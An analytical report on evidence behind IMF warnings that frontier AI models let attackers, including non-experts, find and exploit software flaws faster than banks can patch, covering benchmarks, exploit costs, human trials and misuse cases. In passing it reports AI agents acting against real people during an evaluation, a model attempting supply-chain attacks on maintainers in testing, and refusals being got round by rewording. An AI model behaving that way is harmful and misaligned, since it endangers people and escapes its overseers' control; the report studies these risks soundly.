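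Anthropic ran the trials of its two models itself. Cheng and colleagues wrote that all models got identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Only a Claude model judged these trials, whereas two different models judged most of the others. People checked 58 judgments and found that Claude had wrongly approved two exploits that used an unrelated flaw. All this might account for a few of the 157 successes, but it can't account for the ten-to-one gap with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic ran and judged in the same way.

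GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel, the hardest of the three targets, exploiting 22 flaws to Mythos Preview's 12. The benchmark includes no flaws in Windows, iOS or Android, so the results are little help in assessing the IMF's phrase "every major operating system".

### What an exploit cost in these tests

Both groups published average costs per attempt, though Wang and colleagues had none for Mythos Preview. Multiplying the average cost by the number of attempts and dividing by the number of flaws exploited gives a cost per exploited flaw that includes failed attempts, unlike most of Anthropic's own prices.

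| Test and model | Attempts | Average cost of an attempt | Flaws exploited | Cost per exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, Mythos Preview | 123 | $204 | 18 | About $1,400 |
| ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 | 123 | $51 | 0 | None exploited |
| ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 | 123 | $30 | 0 | None exploited |
| ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 | 898 | $35 | 120 | About $260 |
| ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 | 898 | $25 | 54 | About $420 |
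| ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 | 898 | $22 | 15 | About $1,300 |

Opus 4.6 cost less per attempt than GPT-5.5 but five times as much per working exploit, because it failed so often. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the cost per attempt rose by about a third, but the cost per working exploit fell by nearly 40%. This is good evidence for the IMF's first claim, at least when comparing one AI model with the next.

Each exploit costs more when defences are on. If the same spending had produced only the 21 exploits that GPT-5.5 could still build with the defences on, each would have cost about $1,500. That is close to the $1,400 for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and to Anthropic's figures for its two Linux exploits. The targets are so different that the agreement may be partly luck, but more than one test now supports a cost somewhere in the low thousands of dollars.

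ExploitBench also gives a human price for comparison, which Anthropic's report lacked. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these V8 flaws, even when a patch already exists. Mythos Preview's $1,400 is about a seventh of that. The bounty is what Google will pay for an exploit, not a wage, and it has to compensate researchers for the times someone else submits first.

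The average also covers a wide range. On one of the easier flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded in all three attempts at a median cost of $43. For 20 of the 41 flaws, it produced no full exploit in six attempts, with or without reminders, and further attempts might not have produced one at an affordable cost.

### Seven months ahead of trend

To see how unusual Mythos Preview was, Epoch AI put its roughly fifteen benchmarks on a single scale and drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored what the trend would have predicted for a model released about seven months later (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (interval 1 to 5 months).

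The index also helps explain why some people insisted in the spring that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. They were often looking at results for the earlier checkpoint, which was about level with GPT-5.5, or at old benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

The seven-month jump is large, but if the old trend had continued, models this good at building exploits would have arrived around November 2026 anyway. The interval is wide because there are few models and few hard tests. The benchmarks also overlap a good deal, and most of the jump comes from a handful of them, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model attacks a known weakness, so the index is weak evidence of how well models find new ones.

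### Is Mythos Preview better at finding flaws?

Epoch AI found this unclear. Organisations with access to the model reported far more flaws after April, but they also had Project Glasswing's credits to spend on the search. With that much money, an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program whose code is among the most closely checked in the world, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then reported five problems, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. The other four were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools. This fits Epoch's view that older models were already good at finding vulnerabilities, but the result could also be explained by a strong model searching code with few flaws left. Results from one project aren't enough to distinguish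 between these explanations.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports a clearer difference in tests by the security company XBOW. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But Anthropic had said Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

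The strongest challenge comes from the company AISLE, which claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented in April, including the one in FreeBSD. If small models could have found those flaws, then finding them was already cheap well before Mythos Preview, and restricting access to one model would achieve very little.

As with the FreeBSD flaw, though, recognising a flaw in a given function is easier than finding it in a whole project. In an invented example, a project has 10,000 functions (small units of code), one of which has a serious flaw. A small model spots flawed functions 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would look excellent if tested on only the flawed function, but on the whole project it would raise about 500 alarms, of which at most one would be real. Whoever chose the flawed function for the test had therefore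 already done most of the work of finding the flaw.

AISLE's side could reasonably reply that software can choose the code to examine. A scaffold can split a project into pieces and show the model every one, much as Anthropic started each of its runs from a different file. Small models are cheap enough for that. The cost then depends on how quickly someone can rule out the 499 or 500 false alarms. A model that can build exploits has an advantage here because it can check suspected flaws by trying to exploit them. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. A fair test of AISLE's claim would give the small models whole projects with no hints and count false alarms as well as real flaws found.

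ExploitGym provides some incidental evidence about models' ability to discover flaws. Mythos Preview captured the secret text 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. GPT-5.5 used a different flaw 90 times. Usually the models had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may have been old flaws that the models had learned about in training.

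SCONE-bench, Anthropic's own benchmark, requires a model both to find a flaw in a smart contract and to use it to steal the contract's funds in a simulation. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money without a bank. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that thieves had exploited in 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

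The dollar total depends heavily on which contracts happened to hold a lot of money. Mythos Preview led largely because it broke every contract, including one that no other model broke. The tasks are also easier than searching a browser or an operating system for flaws, because each contract is known in advance to have a flaw worth exploiting. The tests are only loosely comparable to attacks on banks, but they do show models finding and exploiting flaws that they could not have memorized.

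### Results up to December 2026

Newer models soon overtook Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and described it as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 59%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

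GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that benchmark can't measure anything better. OpenAI therefore rebuilt it with flaws from the previous three months, on which the model scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, 39% is the better guide to what it could do with a patch released last week. On ExploitGym it scored 42.4%. If OpenAI used all 898 flaws and the same rules, that is about 381 exploits, more than twice Mythos Preview's 157.

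Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, also ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber. The tasks use current, real software and devices and set a goal without planting a flaw, so many of them require the model to find one first. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs also cost much less, assuming both models have the same price per token. During these tests, it found several zero-days, including one that let it run code on servers with a widely used database. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's content sandbox turned off.

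Neither model solved any task at the highest difficulty, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results are slightly at odds with OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to be rated "Critical" for cyber ability, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. The results and the rating can both be right, because systems described as "hardened" vary widely in how well they are protected.

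AISI had promised harder ranges with real defences, but it then had to pause its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents with internet access acted against real people during an evaluation. Most testing could resume by October with tighter controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrator control of the network's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

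GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run, and GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The cost of the same break-in therefore fell by about 60% from one model to its successor. The "five hours" in headlines such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) is presumably the fastest run.

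AISI said the speed of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range's security design, responded by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Zero Energy's computers ran automatic protection, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them, Zorz reports. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them a better start than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today.

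The tests could also understate what the models can do. A better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model might have produced faster or cheaper break-ins. AISI tested the models working alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

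## Whether non-experts can do it

The IMF gave no source for its third claim, that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws "even when used by non-experts". But the claim's wording is close to that of Anthropic's April report, in which Carlini and colleagues wrote that "non-experts can also leverage Mythos Preview" to find and exploit sophisticated vulnerabilities.

The only evidence cited is one anecdote. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a flaw that would let an attacker run programs on a machine over a network. They left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

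The story is believable, since the FreeBSD exploit also began with a short request that contained no security knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about memory errors could have typed the same request and left the AI to work overnight.

But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried this, what software they attacked or how often they failed. One success in two nights would mean something very different from one in fifty. The engineers worked at an AI company, so they presumably knew how to set up a coding agent and leave it running. They also had colleagues with long experience of exploiting memory errors, who could tell a real result from a false one.

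They probably also had a model with few restrictions. Cloudflare, an internet company with access through Project Glasswing, reported that its version of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of publicly available models. The model still refused some requests, but inconsistently, and rewording a task could change the outcome.

"Non-expert" can mean at least three kinds of people:

- a programmer without security training, who can install tools and read code;
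- a low-skilled criminal, who can run other people's hacking tools but can't write an exploit;
- a person with no technical background, who may never have typed a command.

Anthropic's anecdote is about programmers, but someone reading a post about financial stability is more likely to picture a criminal or a complete beginner. In the June Note, Adrian and colleagues made the safer claim that AI lets "a wider set of actors" carry out sophisticated attacks. That would be true even if AI added only competent programmers to the specialists who could already carry them out.

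### Trials with human participants

The most careful study is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research institute. The researchers gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1. Three of the challenges were attack chains, which are complete attacks made up of several steps.

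AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and a 20-point gap between groups that small can easily arise by chance.

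The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them carry out the attack. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences weren't significant either. The model refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

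RAND published these results in May 2026, when the models used were already out of date. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same challenges from Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND had given its human participants eight hours. The researchers running Claude Code put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

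Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is plausible, but they did not test it on novices. They typed the prompts themselves, knew the challenges and could recognise a stuck process. One model also saved time by building on a break-in that a different model had left behind. However, Opus 4.6 was publicly available, so the result doesn't depend on access to a restricted model.

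Some of the gap between the two RAND studies must come from better models, but some probably comes from having the AI work without a person. A chatbot user has to describe the problem, run the suggested commands and report what happened, and a beginner can go wrong at each step. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of this. The researchers gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 newly written challenges. Novices wrote vague prompts, and some kept repeating a request in the hope of a better answer. The best autonomous agent cost $96 and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points on the same challenges, which would have put it in second place.

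Some people with little security knowledge but plenty of practice with AI also got competitive scores, while people with moderate security knowledge and little AI practice solved few challenges. This makes the story about Anthropic's engineers more credible, since they presumably had that practice. But the groups were small, and Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had solved with AI, so anyone who scored high on that measure already had some experience with hacking.

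A larger contest suggests the opposite of RAND's hint that novices gain most. Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The contest had 36 challenges and lasted 72 hours, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Teams with AI completed more challenges overall, but *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams benefited most and less-skilled teams had weaker results. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

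*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one learner with no experience of breaking into systems and found that an AI agent made it easier to get oriented and choose a strategy. A single learner is weak evidence about non-experts in general. UK AISI has a set of tasks at "technical non-expert" level, but the label describes how difficult the tasks are. The model attempts them alone, so the results don't directly show what a non-expert could do with its help.

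None of these studies gave people Mythos Preview or a stronger model, and no published trial seems to have done so. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that building exploits would require "dramatically less specialist expertise" as models of that strength became widely available. They expected that to happen within six to twelve months. The tests of models working alone make the drop in required expertise likely, but how much a person with no technical background would benefit is still unknown.

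### Low-skilled attackers in 2025 and 2026

Evidence about real criminals comes mainly from companies that caught them. These companies choose which cases to publish, and careless attackers are easier to catch, so the cases can't show how common such attacks are or how often they succeed.

The best-documented case is in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools. The volume of software would normally suggest a well-resourced team.

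In this case, the attacker got in through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no second login check. In several organisations, the attacker then stole the complete database of user credentials. AI found no new flaws, and attempts to exploit known ones mostly failed because the targets had patched them or ran versions that weren't affected. The attacker couldn't repair exploits that didn't work, and moved on to easier victims.

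In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) see a similar weakness in six years of data from student hacking contests. They argue that AI now lets people get the right answer without building the skill. That can win a student points, but the firewall attacker, who also lacked the skill, ran into trouble whenever a real network differed from the plan. However, newer agents are much better at adjusting a plan themselves, so this limit may already be weaker than it was in February.

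Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a low-skilled hacker used Claude to develop, market and distribute several versions of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI built a known type of criminal product for someone who might otherwise have had to buy it. Ransomware does its damage after a break-in, so the case is not evidence that AI found a new way to break in.

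Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks that come closer to the IMF's claim. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist gained administrator access to at least four sites by exploiting a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into serious threats, but does not say how skilled the activist was beforehand or whether Claude or the activist found the flaw.

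AI's role was clearer in the case of a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock, and Claude found several previously unknown ones, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. But the two students were studying computer engineering, and one had already interned at a security company, so they are better described as junior specialists than as non-experts.

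Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, relied mostly on stolen passwords and access keys. They gave Claude a general goal and let it work out how to reach the data, often without understanding the victim's systems themselves. One attack went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Using Claude made the attackers much faster, but their methods were familiar. They all used ordinary Claude models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos-class models.

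There is good evidence that AI helps low-skilled criminals use known methods on many more victims. There is much less evidence for the IMF's claim that AI lets them find and exploit new flaws. The activist is the most likely example of this, but the attacker's skill is uncertain.

### What an attacker still has to do

A working exploit doesn't guarantee a successful attack. In May, Google reported that criminals had used AI to build an exploit for an unknown flaw in a system administration tool and planned to use it on a large scale. Their mistakes in implementing it probably interfered with that plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

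Someone also has to choose the target. In the cases Anthropic investigated, people still did this, reviewed the results, and decided how to make money from them. Knowledge of the target matters more when the software is unusual. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that models are probably weakest on software unlike their training data, such as regional banking systems, but that an attacker who knows such a system well could use a model to probe it. An attacker with that knowledge might still be a security novice.

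Turning access into money takes other skills and contacts. The ShinyHunters affiliates had experience of extortion and channels for selling stolen data, and an exploit provides neither. Smart contracts are an exception because the exploit itself can move the money, as in Anthropic's simulated thefts, though a real thief would still have to spend it without getting caught.

Once attackers are inside a network, they have to find their way from one machine to the next. Until recently, few of them used AI for this. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network.

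This was starting to change. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and more low- and mid-skilled attackers were using Claude during live attacks. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The attackers' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of their risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. But the score measures how worrying an account's use of AI was, not whether its attacks worked.

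In AISI's simulated break-ins, the newest models took over a whole company network without human help, which suggests that the skill needed to move through a network is falling quickly. The tests provide much less evidence about the other skills attackers need, because AISI chose the target and set the goal, and nobody had to sell anything afterwards.

Staying hidden is the hardest of these skills to judge. In Anthropic's September cases, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer could, but that group was experienced. The firewall attacker had AI help at every stage but left attack plans and stolen passwords unencrypted on a public server, where Amazon found them. AISI's tests offer little guidance because nobody was watching for intruders.

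## Why the IMF thought attackers could outpace defenders

The IMF's fourth claim, that attackers have the advantage, is about defenders as much as attackers. No test of a model working alone can settle it, and the IMF supported it with an argument, not with data. The argument takes up only a few sentences of the May post, but it has four steps:

1. With AI, attackers can find and exploit flaws at machine speed.
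2. Repair still depends on people, who have to check a report, write a fix, test it and install it.
3. Systems therefore stay exposed for longer.
4. Banks share software and suppliers, so one flaw exposes many of them at once.

The controlled tests are good evidence for the first step, at least for exploits of known flaws. The other steps depend on how repair works and on who runs the same software.

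### Why repair is slow

Banks have long relied on attackers being slow too, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026), a paper from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Coordinated disclosure often gives suppliers up to 90 days to fix a vulnerability before it is made public, and turning a published proof of concept into an attack on a particular organisation used to take a lot of work.

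Banks used this time to decide what to fix first. They assess each flaw separately, by how severe it is, how likely an attack is and what the affected system does. That works when the number of serious flaws is manageable. When there are too many, banks have to leave the less serious ones until later, and these can become dangerous if an attacker combines several.

The ESRB expects AI to cut the time banks have for patching from weeks to hours. It warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which an attacker can work back from a patch to an exploit before a bank has finished testing and installing the patch.

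AI can also speed up some of the repair work, but it can't make a supplier release an update sooner, and regulators require banks to test and validate changes to important systems. Many banks also run old software that wasn't designed with security in mind.

A bank that skips testing to install a software update before attackers strike may cause an outage itself. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, with no attacker involved. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

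An organisation can also disconnect the system. Morina (2026) reports in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* that in October, security agencies urged organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline. Going offline protects the system at once, but customers lose the service until the system is back online.

### How long a system stays exposed

For a flaw that becomes known when its patch comes out, the timing fits in a short formula. If a bank installs the patch D days after its release and an attacker needs E days from the release to build an exploit, then

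exposed period = D − E days, or zero if E is larger than D.

The following numbers are illustrative.

| Patch installed after (D) | Exploit takes 14 days | Exploit takes half a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16 days exposed | 29.5 days exposed |
| 7 days | Not exposed | 6.5 days exposed |

The slow bank's exposure grows from more than two weeks to about four, and the fast bank, which used to be completely safe from this attacker, is now exposed too. Reasonably prompt patching was enough to avoid the danger altogether under the old timing, but it no longer is when exploits arrive faster.

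Once E is close to zero, further improvements in AI hardly matter. Cutting the exploit time from half a day to one hour adds less than half a day of exposure. Defenders can then reduce exposure only by shortening D. The slow bank could get back to its original 16 days of exposure by installing patches after 16.5 days instead of 30. That is a big change for a bank, but it doesn't require machine speed.

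Exposure isn't the same as a break-in, and if nobody attacks the bank, 29.5 days of exposure do no harm.

The formula counts exposure only from the patch's release, so it can understate exposure to a zero-day, which attackers may exploit long before then. If an attacker has a working exploit 60 days before the maintainer releases a patch, a bank that installs the patch 30 days after its release is exposed for 90 days, and one that installs it after seven days is exposed for 67. Installing the patch quickly still helps, but most of the exposure comes before either bank can install it.

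Setting E to −60 would fit this into the formula, but E would then no longer measure how fast anyone can build an exploit. It would depend mostly on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the maintainer fixes it. The IMF's argument therefore combines two claims. The first is that faster exploit building lengthens exposure to N-days, and the evidence for this is good. The second is that faster discovery would give attackers more zero-days, which is true only if they find flaws that defenders haven't already found.

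### One flaw, many banks

Shared software also lets an attacker reuse an exploit. One that costs $2,000 and works on 200 institutions costs $10 per institution.

The same arithmetic applied before AI, though. If a human expert had charged $40,000 for the same exploit, it would have cost $200 per institution, which is trivial compared with what a thief can take from a bank. A cheaper exploit matters more for a program that only one or two banks use, where $40,000 might have put an attacker off. For widely shared software, saving time matters more than saving money.

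Suppose the 200 institutions install a patch at an even rate over 30 days. An attacker who needs 14 days to develop the exploit finds about 107 of them still unprotected, while one who needs half a day finds about 197. The faster attacker can hit nearly all of them in a single morning, which is the kind of event the IMF worries about.

The $10 doesn't cover the rest of the attack, which the attacker must carry out separately in each network. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. This would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. Attacking 200 networks with Mythos Preview would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million.

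These prices are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds. In April, Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's simulated network was three in ten, so each success cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000 if each attempt used all its tokens. An expert might charge far less, about $2,000, so AI may not have made this part of an attack cheaper in April. By December it almost certainly had, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over a better-protected network for a median of $168.

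### Why a financial authority cares

If one bank loses its computers for a day, its customers and competitors mostly carry on. The danger to the whole system comes from many banks failing together. In a hypothetical example, ten banks each have a 1% chance of an outage on a given day. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is practically zero. If the only possible cause is a flaw they share, that chance is 1%. The average number of outages is the same in both cases, but only the shared flaw can stop a country's payments.

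Banks rely on payments from one another to make their own. If Bank A can't send its payments, Bank B may not have the cash to pay Bank C, and other banks start holding back their own payments because they don't know who will pay them. Some banks have to borrow at short notice, and depositors who can't see their balances may try to withdraw what they can, so even a solvent bank can run out of cash.

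Adrian and colleagues point to two technical failures that spread into core markets, in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025. They describe both as operational disruptions, not attacks, and neither became a financial crisis. Both happened in central systems that banks can't easily replace, where a single break-in might do as much damage as simultaneous break-ins at many banks.

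So far the worst case is hypothetical. In 2024 the IMF wrote that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic", according to the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024). The ESRB's explanation is that attacks rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped, and that large coordinated ones were expensive. It thinks AI could change all three. But in the mildest of its three scenarios, the wider system keeps working. Criminals use AI against small banks and cryptocurrency firms, several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage, and one bank has to be wound down or rescued. The ESRB doesn't say how likely any of the scenarios is.

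### What defenders have in their favour

Defenders can use the same models, and the IMF's May post recommends that they do. This weakens the second step of the IMF's argument, because a model can take over some of the checking and writing that people do now. Models help much less with testing and installation, which are often the slow part inside a bank.

Aldasoro and colleagues think equal access to AI would still favour attackers. A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. A tool that makes it cheaper to find one can therefore help attackers more, even if both sides adopt it equally fast. They also cite Potter and colleagues (2025), who argue that AI is more capable and more widely applicable in attack than in defence.

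The asymmetry is real but easy to overstate. One way in is rarely enough, because an attacker then has to move through the network undetected, and a defender who notices any one of those steps can stop the attack by reacting in time. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's figure that attackers in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine. A security team that takes an hour to look at an alarm will often be too late, while software that automatically isolates a suspicious machine might act in time. Such software depends on good data, and Adrian and colleagues note that many firms lack both good data and well-integrated systems.

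Defenders may also get the strongest models first, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. How much this helps depends on whether they can finish repairs before attackers get comparable models. Suppose defenders have a 180-day lead. If finding a flaw takes 20 days, releasing a patch takes another 90 and installing it takes 30, they finish with 40 days to spare. A bank that needs 90 days to install the patch would still be exposed for 20 days after the lead ends.

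A lead doesn't help defenders against attackers who can build exploits from patches without the newest model. Each patch reveals a flaw these attackers might never have found, and they only need to build an exploit before the slowest banks install the patch. If defenders use AI to find a thousand old flaws, they release a thousand patches, each with its own period D − E. Patching is still much better than leaving the flaws for attackers to find, but a successful search can raise the risk for a while.

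Defenders have better access to source code than attackers only when the software is closed, and this advantage belongs mostly to the company that wrote it. A bank that buys a payment program usually doesn't get the source code, so it relies on its supplier to look for vulnerabilities.

The strongest reply is that a maintainer has to fix a flaw only once for everybody. As with the $2,000 exploit, the cost can be divided among many institutions, so spending $2,000 to find and fix a flaw in software that 200 of them use comes to $10 each. A cloud provider that runs the software for its customers can install the fix for all of them at once. Shared suppliers, which the IMF treats mainly as a danger, can therefore also shorten the time that institutions are exposed.

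Someone has to pay for the search, however. If fixing a flaw costs $2,000 and saves each of the 200 institutions $100 in expected losses, the fix is worth $20,000 to them together, but no single institution would spend $2,000 to save $100. For this reason, Aldasoro and colleagues expect firms to search too little, and they call for coordinated scanning and information-sharing. Anthropic's free credits and donations partly addressed this problem by letting maintainers search without weighing the cost against their own benefit.

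### The long run and the transition

Anthropic expects defenders to win eventually. In their April report on Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues compared AI models to fuzzers, which are automated testing tools. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that attackers would use them to find more flaws, and attackers did. Fuzzers are now a standard part of defence, and large projects run them continuously on important open-source software. The researchers expected AI to follow the same path, with developers using it to remove flaws before releasing code. But they also expected a difficult transition in which attackers could have the advantage.

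If developers remove flaws before release, the IMF's second and third steps matter much less, because there is nothing for attackers to study and no patch for banks to be slow to install. The IMF made the same point about development in May, though it did not predict whether attackers or defenders would win.

A simple model shows how the transition could be hard even if defence wins in the end. In the model, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. Defenders fix whatever they find, so attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss, on average 100 × p × (1 − p). When p is 10%, attackers have 9 usable flaws. When better tools raise p to 50% for both sides, attackers have 25. At 90% they have 9 again, and at 99% they have about one.

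Attackers gain at first and lose later, even though both sides improve equally throughout. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reached a similar result more formally in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their models of attacks on software, growing investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

The example favors defenders by assuming that they fix every flaw immediately and that nobody adds new code. Real programs change every week, and AI now writes much of the new code, so the supply of flaws may never run out. But the example favors attackers by treating the two searches as independent. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer for attackers who search second. Nobody knows p for a real program, so the example can't show whether the worst is already over.

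Fuzzers are also only a partial precedent for AI. A fuzzer finds crashes, but a person still has to do the difficult work of building an exploit. The newest models can often do both. Attackers therefore get more from AI than they got from fuzzers, but so do defenders, because a model can suggest a fix, which a fuzzer can't.

The ESRB likewise expects AI to favour defence over a longer horizon, "as has been the case with previous technological shifts", but it doesn't name the shifts. In the short to medium term, it expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage. Neither Anthropic nor the ESRB says how many years the short term might last.

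### What the IMF and the Financial Stability Board said later

The IMF's unqualified conclusion in May that attackers "have the advantage" goes further than the reason it gave. If an attack *can* happen faster than a repair, attackers will sometimes win. Whether they have an overall advantage also depends on how often they win, how many flaws defenders fix first, and what other obstacles attackers face.

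The June Note's "potentially" fits the argument better. Adrian and colleagues also wrote that AI-enabled defences "may not fully offset" the risks, which means defences could still offset most of them. Elsewhere they mentioned the time until attackers and defenders reach "a new equilibrium", so they too seem to have had a transition in mind.

The Fund's public statements did not become steadily more cautious. *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that earlier in June its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system". She also said that patching costs money, which governments with tight budgets may not have. In July, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) set out three priorities: closer international cooperation on cyber defence, better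 oversight of AI-driven trading and lending, and a clearer view of where firms use AI.

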